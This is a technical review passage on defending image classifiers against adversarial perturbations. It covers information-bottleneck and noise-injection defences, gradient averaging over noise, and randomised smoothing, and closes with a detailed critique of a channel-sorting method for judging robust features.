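Fischer and Alemi reported that CEB networks resisted PGD attacks better than adversarially trained networks, under both the L-infinity and L2 norms, with no loss of clean accuracy. Alemi then re-examined the claim with Korshunova and others.

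On MNIST, the ten VIB networks trained for each value of β all had clean accuracy between 98.2% and 98.9%. Under FGSM, they were much more accurate than ordinary networks. But some still scored above 10% at a budget of 0.5 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), which is enough to turn every image the same grey and reduce accuracy to about 10%. FGSM had therefore failed to find more damaging perturbations that existed within the budget.

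Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.2, restarting it from an increasing number of random points. With enough restarts, the accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks could be less robust than the ordinary network when the attack used restarts.

Restarts matter most when the loss surface is rough or flat, because a single run then often gets stuck. If an attack succeeds from one starting point in ten for each image, a single run would reduce the network's accuracy on those images to 90%, while 50 independent runs would reduce it to about 0.5%. Restarts had made little difference for the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

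The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s with a bottleneck near the end, trained without adversarial examples. Some of the ordinary, undefended networks used for comparison had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. These networks had overfitted, and they may have been so confident that the cross-entropy loss had almost no gradient for PGD to follow. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 has the same effect.

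The final test combined three attacks: APGD on the cross-entropy, APGD on logit differences, and MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. The first two used 100 steps and five restarts each, and the third used 200 steps and ten restarts. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely between random seeds, and the best reached 15.8% against perturbations of up to 8/255. That network's loss was flat over large areas around a test image, which explains why attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy did badly.

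Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks, but leave open whether bottlenecks help at all. Some CEB networks did clearly better than undefended networks under the strongest attack. The variation between seeds might come from poor starting weights, the difficulty of training bottlenecks, or attacks that were still too weak. Korshunova and colleagues also suggest that CEB might protect against much smaller perturbations, and that bottlenecks might work better when combined with adversarial training.

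### Later attempts to limit information

Hua and colleagues knew of this criticism and tried to improve VIB. They treat a picture's content as robust and its style as non-robust, and add noise to a middle layer. For each noise sample, they divide the change in the output by the size of the noise. An extra loss keeps this ratio the same across samples, which is meant to remove the influence of style. The table compares their method with others.

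| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, 20-step PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.76% | 0.0% | 0.63% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 66.06% | 41.84% | 25.88% | 3.98% |
| Hua and colleagues' method | 81.07% | 53.71% | 50.81% | 14.06% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.31% | 69.84% | 56.43% | 41.87% |

The new method roughly matches adversarial training under FGSM, but under PGD it falls 16 points behind on MNIST and 28 on Fashion-MNIST. Attacks with many restarts had reduced the accuracy of VIB networks on MNIST to zero, so the PGD figures for both bottleneck methods are probably too high as well.

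A penalty on information can even make a network more fragile. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, mainly studied how to defend face-recognition networks against attackers who reconstruct the faces in the training data. One such defence, mutual information defence (MID), penalises the information that a middle layer carries about the input. They ran the full AutoAttack on networks with and without MID.

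| Data and network | Defence | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | None | 95.0% | 89.6% | 19.4% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | MID | 92.4% | 82.5% | 9.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | None | 83.8% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | MID | 80.2% | 54.2% | 13.9% |
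| CelebA, ResNet-18 | None | 85.9% | 74.6% | 8.4% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | MID | 73.7% | 45.2% | 16.8% |

At the usual attack budget of about 8/255, no network's accuracy exceeded 0.4%. At 0.0005, about an eighth of one colour step, the information penalty lowered accuracy in all four cases. At 0.0025, it lowered accuracy on FaceScrub but raised it on CelebA. Torp and colleagues conclude that such defences unintentionally shift networks towards non-robust features. The CelebA results at 0.0025 don't quite fit that conclusion, but nothing in the table suggests that penalising information gives useful robustness.

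The penalty may also have removed little information. On FaceScrub with the ResNet-152, Torp and colleagues used a statistic called HSIC to measure how strongly four layers depended on the input. With MID, HSIC hardly changed in the first three layers and fell from 72.7 to 62.0 in the last.

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, argue that earlier bottlenecks resist attacks poorly because they add random noise to bound the mutual information. Their method adds no noise. Instead, it trains a second network to estimate the mutual information while the classifier learns to reduce that estimate. They found the best robustness at the "knee" of the curve relating compression to prediction, where further compression starts to reduce accuracy much more sharply.

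The idea that bottlenecks are inherently robust persists. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proposes a bottleneck for data with wrong labels and argues that it inherits VIB's robustness in theory, though it also tests this with attacks. Given the results on MNIST, inheriting VIB's robustness is a weak reason to favor the new method.

### Averaging gradients over the noise

Other defences add noise without any information penalty. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) distinguishes three kinds, which add noise to the input, the intermediate features or the weights. All three change the gradient every time the network runs, so an attacker who follows one gradient may be following mostly noise.

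Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), published in 2019 by Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan, adds noise to the weights or activations and learns how much to add. It replaces each value v with

v + αη,

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the values in that layer. The scale α is learned during adversarial training, and a whole layer can share one α, or each channel or value can have its own.

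An attacker cannot know which noise the network will draw next, so the perturbation must work on average. The standard response is to run the network T times on the same image, with fresh noise z_t each time, and average the gradients:

(1/T) Σ_t ∇_x L(f(x, z_t), y).

PGD then steps along the average of the gradients from different noise samples, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the part of the gradient that all noise samples share has length 1, and the random part typically has length 5. A single gradient then has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the shared direction. Averaging 25 gradients shrinks the random part to about 1 and raises the similarity to about 0.7, and averaging 100 raises it to about 0.9.

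In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) applied this to PNI. They trained ResNet-50s adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The table shows their results at a budget of 4/255.

| Where the noise enters | Clean accuracy | PGD, one gradient per step | PGD, 25 gradients averaged |
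|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Weights, one scale per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one scale per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one scale per value | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Activations, one scale per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Activations, one scale per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

Under ordinary PGD, every kind of noise appears to raise accuracy, by up to 12 points. When the attack averages its gradients, every noisy network is less robust than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes. At 4/255, adding noise to its weights raised accuracy under PGD from 27.24% to 31.07%, but accuracy fell to 25.90% when the attack averaged only five gradients.

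The noisy networks also have higher clean accuracy, which may help to explain their lower robustness. Adversarial training attacks the network at every step, and the noise may have weakened those attacks too. Training against weaker attacks usually gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness.

Many researchers ruled out gradient masking by checking for five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and PNI had shown none of them. Besides the three described earlier, the signs are that random sampling finds adversarial examples an attack missed, and that a larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the test, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

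### Newer defences based on noise

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the shape of the noise matters. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and measured how attacks changed the activations of its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes, so it was strongest in the directions that attacks affected most. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on unmodified images with the noise present.

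At a budget of 0.10, accuracy under AutoPGD (APGD) was 54% with this noise, 37% with noise that kept each unit's variance but removed the correlations, and 26% with equal noise in all units. At a larger budget, the network without noise scored zero. The noise's special shape helped much less against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and only at the largest budgets. Part of its advantage may therefore come from disrupting gradients. Averaging the gradients over the noise would test this directly.

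The noise also didn't need to match attacks closely. A covariance measured from pictures with plain Gaussian noise gave 69% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.04, compared with 72% for the covariance measured from attacks.

In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) achieve a much larger gain. They start with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-4, freeze its weights and insert small trainable modules before its activation functions. They train these modules on attacked images with added Gaussian noise. At test time, they add the noise once, smooth the image with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter, and use a single random prediction. Their attacks average gradients over the noise and pass through the whole system, including the filter.

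| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.19% | 46.99% |
| With modules and noise | 82.97% | 69.99% |
| With modules, noise and filter | 82.31% | 76.11% |
| With modules, noise switched off at test time | 81.90% | 37.38% |

For noisy networks, "AutoAttack" here means a randomised version that uses two kinds of APGD. The 76.11% is higher than the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' far larger network reached, and Ye and colleagues used no extra training images. But without the noise, the adapted network is less robust than the original, so the training doesn't seem to have made its features more robust in general.

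Ye and colleagues found that gradients from different noise samples are nearly at right angles to each other. This could make the network more robust, because one perturbation has to work for all the samples. To a first approximation, the most that a perturbation can raise the average loss is

ε ‖E[g]‖₁,

where g is the gradient for one noise sample and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Gradients that point in unrelated directions largely cancel, which makes this limit small. But the same property makes the average hard to estimate. With K samples, the mean squared error is V/K, where V is the variance of the gradients. If the shared part is small compared with V, an attack needs many samples to find it. Weak attacks and real robustness can therefore produce the same score.

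Without the filter, accuracy fell as the attacker averaged more gradients. The filter reduced this problem at the sampling levels Ye and colleagues tried, but it applies the same operation 50 times, and Athalye and colleagues found that such long chains of computation can make gradients vanish. Ye and colleagues report that the network also resisted other adaptive attacks and attacks that don't use gradients. But attacks with much more averaging, or with a simpler substitute for the filter's gradient, might lower the score considerably.

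The score is also an average over random predictions. If the network classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit it repeatedly will succeed after about ten attempts on average.

### Putting robustness into the objective

Some methods penalise fragility directly. The robust information bottleneck of Pensia and colleagues, for example, penalises Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to the input. They proved that limiting Fisher information also limits mutual information. The reverse doesn't hold, since a unit can transmit very little information and still be very sensitive.

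One of their examples has two classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a variance of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. If Z is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is the sum of the squared weights. With almost no penalty, the best classifier gives the second coordinate ten times as much weight as the first. As the penalty grows, the two weights become equal. In the example of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training similarly moved weight away from the coordinate with low variance.

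Pensia and colleagues tested the method on MNIST using FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and ten random starts. Without the penalty, accuracy under attack was 14.31% for a one-layer network and 2.6% for a deeper one. Increasing the penalty raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, though in the deeper network too strong a penalty lowered both. Accuracy was lower under PGD but followed the same trend. They acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated the classifier, so the experiment is evidence that the penalty improves robustness, but not that it provides a usable defence.

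*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which uses an adversarially trained teacher network instead. The student learns to predict the teacher's class probabilities. For the input term, the reference distribution is a Gaussian centred on the teacher's features for the same image, so the penalty becomes the squared distance between the student's and teacher's features.

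This is a bottleneck only in a limited sense, because the reference changes with every image. A student that copies the teacher's features exactly incurs no penalty, however much information about the image those features contain. The penalty therefore makes the student resemble a robust network, which is a more direct way to make it robust than compression.

It does work under AutoAttack. The table gives Kuang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18s trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

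| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.97% | 47.73% |
| CEB with adversarial training | 82.87% | 48.87% |
| TRADES | 83.74% | 49.58% |
| RSLAD (teacher's probabilities only) | 83.38% | 51.52% |
| IBD | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Without adversarial training of the student, IBD still had 25.49% robust accuracy, while CEB had none. Korshunova and colleagues' best CEB network had done better, but their results depended heavily on the random seed.

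Further experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from the teacher's probabilities. When the student learned from the true labels instead, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.11% to 48.35%. With probabilities from a teacher that was not robust, it fell to 43.79%. When the student used the robust teacher's probabilities but didn't match its features, accuracy was 51.48%, so the feature-matching term, which stands in for compression, adds only about 0.6 points.

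Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reproduced IBD and got similar results, with 83.25% accuracy on clean images and 51.81% under AutoAttack. IBD uses an attention module to decide which teacher layers each student layer should copy. In their main set-up, the attention weights became almost equal, and removing the module left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged at 51.93%. Adding a second teacher trained only on clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.02% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at 51.89%, but training took about 1.5 times as long.

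### Noise with a guarantee

A better attack could lower any of the scores so far. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added to the pixels, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a precise guarantee for this procedure under the L2 norm.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives the class "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of copies by the length of δ. The original and shifted clouds overlap, so the share of "cat" answers can fall only so far. In the worst case it becomes

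Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. This stays above one half, so "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.32 if p is 90%, 0.58 if p is 99% and 0.77 if p is 99.9%. The proof covers every perturbation within the radius and uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. The share of test images classified correctly with a large enough radius is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper limit.

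More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers both p and clean accuracy. The guarantee is also less useful under the L-infinity norm. For CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Covering all of these changes with σ = 0.5 would require the network to give the same answer for more than 99.97% of noisy copies.

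In the theorem, δ is measured where the noise is added. Noise in a middle layer could guarantee a radius for changes to that layer's activations, but an attacker changes the pixels. Converting that radius into one for the image requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change. If they amplify it at most tenfold, a radius of 0.58 in the middle layer guarantees a radius of only 0.058 in the image.

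## Objections to assessing a model by its sorted channels

Sorting a classifier's channels may not show how much of its accuracy depends on robust features. With only its robust channels, Kim, Lee and Ro's VGG-16 classified 99.38% of PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 44.71% for the whole network, but there are several reasons to doubt that this gap measures robustness.

Published work supports two of the objections. *Don't be fooled* proves that explanations that use the true label can leak it, although it doesn't discuss channel sorting, and Kim, Lee and Ro report that their own method fails on standard models. The other objections are new analysis of their equations, settings and tables, though some of the same points may appear in the public reviews of their paper. Both derivations follow the algorithm as printed and have not been checked against the released code that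 Byung-Kwan Lee, a co-author, lists for the paper. If the code differs from the printed algorithm, the derivations may not apply to the reported results.

### Fitting the mask to the true label

The mask, which specifies the channels to keep, comes from a search that uses the test image's true label. A classifier in use does not have this label, so it could not reach the 99.38% accuracy.

The results on unmodified images suggest how much the label helps. Keeping only the robust channels raised VGG-16's accuracy from 79.73% to 99.87%, so the masks corrected at least 99% of the network's mistakes. Resistance to attack cannot explain this gain, since none of these images had been attacked.

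A mask can produce such results even if all the channels are equally robust. In the example below, four channels each contribute to the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog". The picture shows a cat, and the attack lowers every contribution by 0.5.

| Channels kept | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2.5 |
| B | +1 | +0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 |
| D | −2 | −2.5 |
| All four | +1 (cat) | −1 (dog) |
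| A and B | +4 (cat) | +3 (cat) |
| C and D | −3 (dog) | −4 (dog) |

Channels A and B look robust and C and D look non-robust, but the attack changed all four by the same amount. A search given the label "dog" could keep C and D instead and seem just as successful.

*Don't be fooled* proves a more general result about methods that select part of an input to explain a prediction. Measured by the average log-probability of the correct label, the selected part can predict the label better than the full input only if the method uses the true label to make its selection.

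Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 60% and a dog with probability 40%. A prediction from the full picture can average a log-probability of at most −0.67, which it reaches by giving those same probabilities. Suppose also that the prediction is 90% cat from the ear alone and 90% dog from the tail alone. A method that is given the label can select the ear for cats and the tail for dogs, which raises the average to −0.11. Without the label, a method must make the same selection whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

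The paper also gives the example of a hospital discharge summary that might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

The theorem is about the best possible predictions from each set of features, and trained networks fall short of those. A mask chosen without the label could therefore still improve accuracy somewhat. In tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, *Don't be fooled* found slight gains for two label-free methods and larger gains for methods that used the label.

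Label-free separation of features inside networks also brings much smaller gains than the 55 points that the masks add under PGD. Kim, Cho and colleagues, whose module learns the separation during training, report improvements of up to 8.57%. Lee and Ro first used channel sorting with test labels to fit a helpful perturbation to each CIFAR-10 test image, which raised accuracy under PGD by 26 to 31 points across four kinds of adversarial training. Their final defence, which uses the sorting without test labels, gained 1.5 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. The attacks and procedures differ, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the larger gain came from the labels.

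### Why the other channels predict the attacker's class

Kim, Lee and Ro also found that the non-robust channels predicted the same wrong class as the whole network in about 93% of successful attacks on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Removing the channels that favour the true class could produce much of this agreement.

Let M be the score of the attacker's class minus the score of the true class. If each class score is a sum of contributions from separate channels, then

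M(non-robust) = M(all) − M(robust),

apart from a small correction for the constants in the final layer. After a successful attack, M(all) is positive. If the search finds channels that restore the true class, M(robust) is negative. M(non-robust) must then be positive and larger than M(all), so the non-robust channels cannot predict the true class.

The remaining channels could still predict a third class, so the algebra alone doesn't guarantee 93% agreement. But the attacker's class already has the highest score in the whole network, and the search isn't designed to remove the evidence for that class in particular. High agreement is therefore likely whether or not the remaining channels are more fragile than the others.

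### Attacks on a different network

The attacks in these experiments all targeted the whole network, not the masked one that Kim, Lee and Ro then tested. An attacker who wanted to fool the robust channels would instead follow the gradient of the network that contains only those channels.

The CW results illustrate the problem. CW fooled the whole VGG-16 more often than PGD did, but when only the robust channels were kept, accuracy was slightly higher under CW than under PGD, and almost the same as on unmodified images. CW looks for the smallest change that fools its target, and Kim, Lee and Ro didn't require it to fool the network by any margin. A change just large enough to fool the whole network has little effect on a masked network whose margin is much larger. In the four-channel example, masking raises the margin from 1 to 4.

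The masks also come from the unmodified version of each image, which a defender would not have. In the second experiment, the search used the attacked images but still used their true labels.

Attacking the masked network would be a better test, but it wouldn't fix the problem with the labels. If choosing the mask with the label has widened the margin, an attack with the usual budget may fail even though the individual channels are no more robust than before.

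### A bottleneck weight chosen by its results

Kim, Lee and Ro chose the bottleneck weight β separately for each network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using curves of the two channel groups' accuracy at different values of β. They then reported the groups' accuracy at the chosen values as evidence that the sorting works. Some of the difference between the groups therefore comes from choosing a β that made it large.

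When the non-robust group becomes more accurate than the robust group at high β, Kim, Lee and Ro conclude that β is too large and has put robust channels in the non-robust group. On that reading, the curves can only show that β was poorly chosen, so no result could count against the method.

Comparing two models is also difficult because the chosen β was 0.3 for VGG-16 on SVHN and 1.0 for the WideResNet, so a difference in the number of robust channels could come from β alone. It would be better to choose β on separate images, use the same value for every model, and report the results over the whole range of β.

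### What the information loss measures

Kim, Lee and Ro describe their information loss as a limit on how much information about the image passes through the layer. That description relies on the bound of Alemi and colleagues, which holds only if the reference distribution is the same for every image. Kim, Lee and Ro write the reference as q(Z) when they derive the bound, but then set it to a Gaussian whose mean is the image's own activations, so the loss doesn't bound the mutual information.

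The two Gaussians in the loss have the same mean, so the activations cancel out and only the variances remain. Adding 100 to every number in a channel's map wouldn't change its natural variance v_k, so it wouldn't change the loss either. That variance is also calculated across positions in a single image, so it doesn't measure how much the channel varies between images.

Suppose a channel has a natural variance of 0.04, and its value at one position has a variance of 1 across images. If those values are Gaussian, the formula for a noisy channel gives the information that passes at that position.

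| Noise variance | Information loss | Information that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 nats | 3.33 bits |
| 0.04 | 0 nats | 2.35 bits |
| 0.48 | 0.78 nats | 0.81 bits |
| 4.00 | 1.81 nats | 0.16 bits |

The loss is almost the same at noise variances of 0.01 and 0.48, although about four times as much information passes at 0.01. The loss is zero when 2.35 bits still pass. Above the natural variance, the loss rises as the information falls, which is the opposite of how a bottleneck should behave. When β is very large, a true bottleneck passes no information, but this search settles at 2.35 bits.

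Schulz and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same reference for every image, and the channel sorting could do the same. Without that change, the noise scales may still be useful for ranking channels, but information theory would not support the ranking, so it would need separate evidence.

### Why no channel should end up robust

A fully converged search cannot class any channel as robust if only an affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant) and a softmax follow the point where the search adds noise. The same is true if average pooling also follows that point, because an average is a weighted sum.

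Let a be the list of class scores without noise, and let w_k be the list of weights that connect channel k to the classes. For simplicity, each channel here is a single number. With noise, the scores are

a + Σ_k σ_k ξ_k w_k,

and the cross-entropy is

log Σ_i e^(score_i) − score_y.

The noise has mean zero, so it doesn't change the average of the second term. The first term is a convex function of the scores, so its average at two points is never below its value at their midpoint. Noise values of +ξ_k and −ξ_k are equally likely, and increasing σ_k moves them further apart. The average cross-entropy therefore never falls as σ_k rises.

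For example, suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is higher by 2, so the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. If noise changes this lead to 1 or 3 with equal probability, the average cross-entropy rises to 0.181. If the network is wrong and the true class is behind by 2, the same noise still raises the average, from 2.127 to 2.181.

The information loss for one channel changes with its noise scale at the rate

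(σ_k² − v_k) / σ_k³.

The information loss falls as the noise variance σ_k² rises to the natural variance v_k, then increases. Adding noise beyond v_k also cannot lower the average cross-entropy, so for any β above zero, the best noise variance is at most v_k. A channel is classed as robust only if its noise variance exceeds T, the largest natural variance in the layer, so no channel can be classed as robust at the optimum.

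Kim, Lee and Ro did find robust channels, so at least one assumption must fail in their experiments. One possible reason is the point where the noise enters. Lee and Ro place the sorting at the last convolutional layer, before the global average pooling or the fully connected layer. If the network applies its last ReLU (the function that sets negative values to zero) after the noise, the rest of the network is no longer affine.

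A ReLU turns some of the noise into a constant boost. If an activation is 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the average output is 0.40 instead of 0, because the ReLU removes only the negative values. With independent noise at each position of an 8 by 8 map, average pooling reduces the standard deviation of the output to about 0.07 but leaves the boost at 0.40. If the channel's weights favour the true class, this boost lowers the cross-entropy. The search could then give such a channel a lot of noise because of the class it supports, even if its original value was not robust, and this would also leak the label into the mask.

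Max pooling can have a similar effect, since the largest of four independent Gaussian noise values averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.

Even then, the threshold favours some channels over others. To hold a channel's noise variance at T, the average cross-entropy must fall with each unit increase in σ_k at a rate of

β (1 − v_k/T) / √T.

With β = 0.3 and T = 0.25, a channel with a natural variance of 0.04 needs a push of 0.50 to count as robust. A channel with a natural variance of 0.24 needs only 0.024, about a twentieth as much, because its activations vary more across the picture. That variance can be a rough estimate. In a standard VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 picture leaves only a 2 by 2 map per channel in the last convolutional layer, so each channel's variance is calculated from four numbers.

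Unfinished optimisation is another possible reason. Every channel starts with a noise variance of 0.48. If T is lower, every channel starts in the robust group, and a search that stops too soon will leave some there. If each step uses only one noise sample, the noise scales will also fluctuate, which may push a channel across the threshold if its natural variance is close to T. An assessor can test for both problems by recording T, running the search longer, averaging over more noise samples and checking whether the same channels remain robust.

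### Comparing attacks under different limits

Kim, Lee and Ro use the success of their NRF attack as further evidence that the non-robust channels are the weak point. But NRF has an L2 limit, while PGD and AutoAttack have an L-infinity limit, so lower accuracy under NRF doesn't show that it is the better attack, since it may have made larger changes.

The size of the L2 limit is also unclear. Kim, Lee and Ro give it as 0.01, which could mean three things for a CIFAR-10 image:

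- If it is the ordinary L2 distance, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each colour value by only 0.05 steps out of 255. This is far too little to halve the accuracy of an adversarially trained network.
- If it is the root of the mean squared change, each value can move by about 2.6 steps, for an L2 distance of 0.55.
- If it is the mean squared change, each value can move by about 25 steps, for an L2 distance of 5.5. The L-infinity attacks can change each value by less than 8 steps.

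Even the comparison with CW, which has the same limit as NRF, may be unfair. NRF's objective also rewards large gradients, so it may produce larger perturbations within that limit. Comparing the actual perturbation sizes would show whether it does.

A separate problem is that accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under FAB in 14 of the table's 18 combinations of data set, network and training method, by up to 7.2 points. FAB is one of the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, so accuracy cannot be higher under AutoAttack if both ran in full with the same settings on the same images. For a WideResNet trained with MART on Tiny-ImageNet, the table gives 25.0% under AutoAttack and 17.8% under FAB. If the FAB figure is right, the true robust accuracy is at most 17.8%.

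The comparison between the two groups of channels also lacks a baseline. On SVHN, increasing the gradient in the WideResNet's non-robust channels lowered accuracy only 0.9 to 3.1 points more than doing so in its robust channels, depending on the training method. A larger group of channels usually has a larger total gradient, so group size may explain some of this difference. Repeating the attack with random groups of the same sizes would test this.

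### Random noise and worst-case changes

An assessor often doesn't know in advance whether a model is robust, but Kim, Lee and Ro restrict their method to adversarially trained models. They argue that in a standard model, a channel's value for prediction doesn't reveal whether the channel is robust. But the search measures this same value in adversarially trained models. These models still lose much of their accuracy under attack, so they must also use some fragile features, and the search can't be relied on to find them.

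The definition of a robust feature concerns the worst change an attacker can make to each image, averaged over the data. The search instead adds random noise to a middle layer. If a channel has 64 positions, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each position typically moves the channel's average by about 1/8. An attacker who can move every position by 1 in the same direction moves the average by 1.

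The noise search also doesn't account for the layers before the noise. It measures how much noise a channel tolerates, which depends on how the later layers use the channel, but an attacker's ability to move the channel depends on the earlier layers. Suppose the prediction stays the same under a change of 1 in channel A or 0.2 in channel B. If a permitted change to the pixels can move A by 5 but B by only 0.05, A is the more vulnerable channel, although the noise search would rank it as more robust.

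Kim, Lee and Ro justify the noise scale by treating it as a measure of the correlation between a channel and the label. Measuring a correlation requires many images with different labels, but each search uses one image with one label. The same channel can therefore count as robust for one image and non-robust for another, even though the model hasn't changed.

### When using the label is legitimate

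The best defence of the method is that an explanation needs a class to explain. To find which channels support the answer "deer", the search must be given "deer" as the class. *Don't be fooled* accepts this use. Its example is a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, where chemists may want to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability that it does so. The class is the same for every molecule, so the choice of class doesn't reveal anything about any individual molecule.

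The masks can be defended as explanations. An assessor could fit one mask for "deer" and another for "frog" to the same attacked photograph, and compare which channels support each answer. The masked network's accuracy would then show only whether the search for each mask had worked, and would not measure the model's robustness.

Using the network's own prediction instead of the true label keeps the true label from leaking into the explanation. But *Don't be fooled* proves that the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is, because it may leave out evidence for other classes. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes could miss much of the evidence that the patient will survive.

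Labels are available during training, so Lee and Ro can reasonably sort the channels of training images and then test the new network without labels. The improvement they measured is a fair result, even if the channels they call non-robust don't match the formal definition.

### Controls an assessor could run

One test of the masks is to fit each one to a randomly chosen wrong class and measure how often the masked network predicts that class. If the robust channels carry reliable evidence for the true class, the network should seldom predict the wrong one. If it does so nearly as often as it predicted the true class in the original experiment, the search can find a mask to support any label, and the 99.87% result is weak evidence about the model. A related test is to train a small classifier to predict the label from the mask alone. Accuracy well above chance would show that the masks themselves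 contain information about the label.

One control is to fit the mask to the class that the network predicts for the image it receives, attacked or not. If the search only confirms the label it is given, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 will stay near 79.73% on unmodified images and 44.71% under PGD. This control is strict, since a successful attack also gives the search the wrong label. *CIFS* (2021) found that selecting channels by the top prediction fails for this reason, and used the top two predictions instead. The full network then had 54.96% accuracy on attacked images, about 6 points higher than its helper classifiers' 48.72%. However, Gonçalves and colleagues later found that CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. An assessor could also test the method fairly without the true label by fitting one mask for every class and predicting the class whose search ends with the lowest loss.

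One control compares the sorted group for each image with a random group of the same number of channels. The later layers were never trained with channels missing, so accuracy may fall whichever channels are removed. A random group may also predict the attacker's class quite often, because it contains a sample of the evidence available to the whole network. The 93% agreement is therefore informative only insofar as it exceeds the agreement for random groups.

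One could sort the channels on many training images, keep those that are robust in most of them, and use this single mask for every test image. If robustness is a property of the channels, the mask should raise robust accuracy without any test labels. The closest existing result is discouraging, because accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed when Gonçalves and colleagues removed the channels inside their learned mask.

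The evaluation should run AutoAttack on the network with the fixed mask in place, at the same norm and budget as for the whole network. If the mask changes with each image, the attack must also account for how the perturbation changes the mask, and average its gradients over the noise in the mask search. Masks that never depend on the test labels keep label leakage out of this comparison.

An assessor could also leave out the noise and measure each channel against the definition of a robust feature. The assessor would treat the channel's average activation as a feature, scale it across the data, and use PGD on many images to push it as far as possible in the direction that weakens its correlation with a class. The average result estimates the channel's robust usefulness for that class. The estimate is an upper limit because PGD may miss the worst change, and attacking every channel separately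 takes a lot of computation. But the method also works on standard models, and it uses the label only to measure a correlation over many images, as the definition does.
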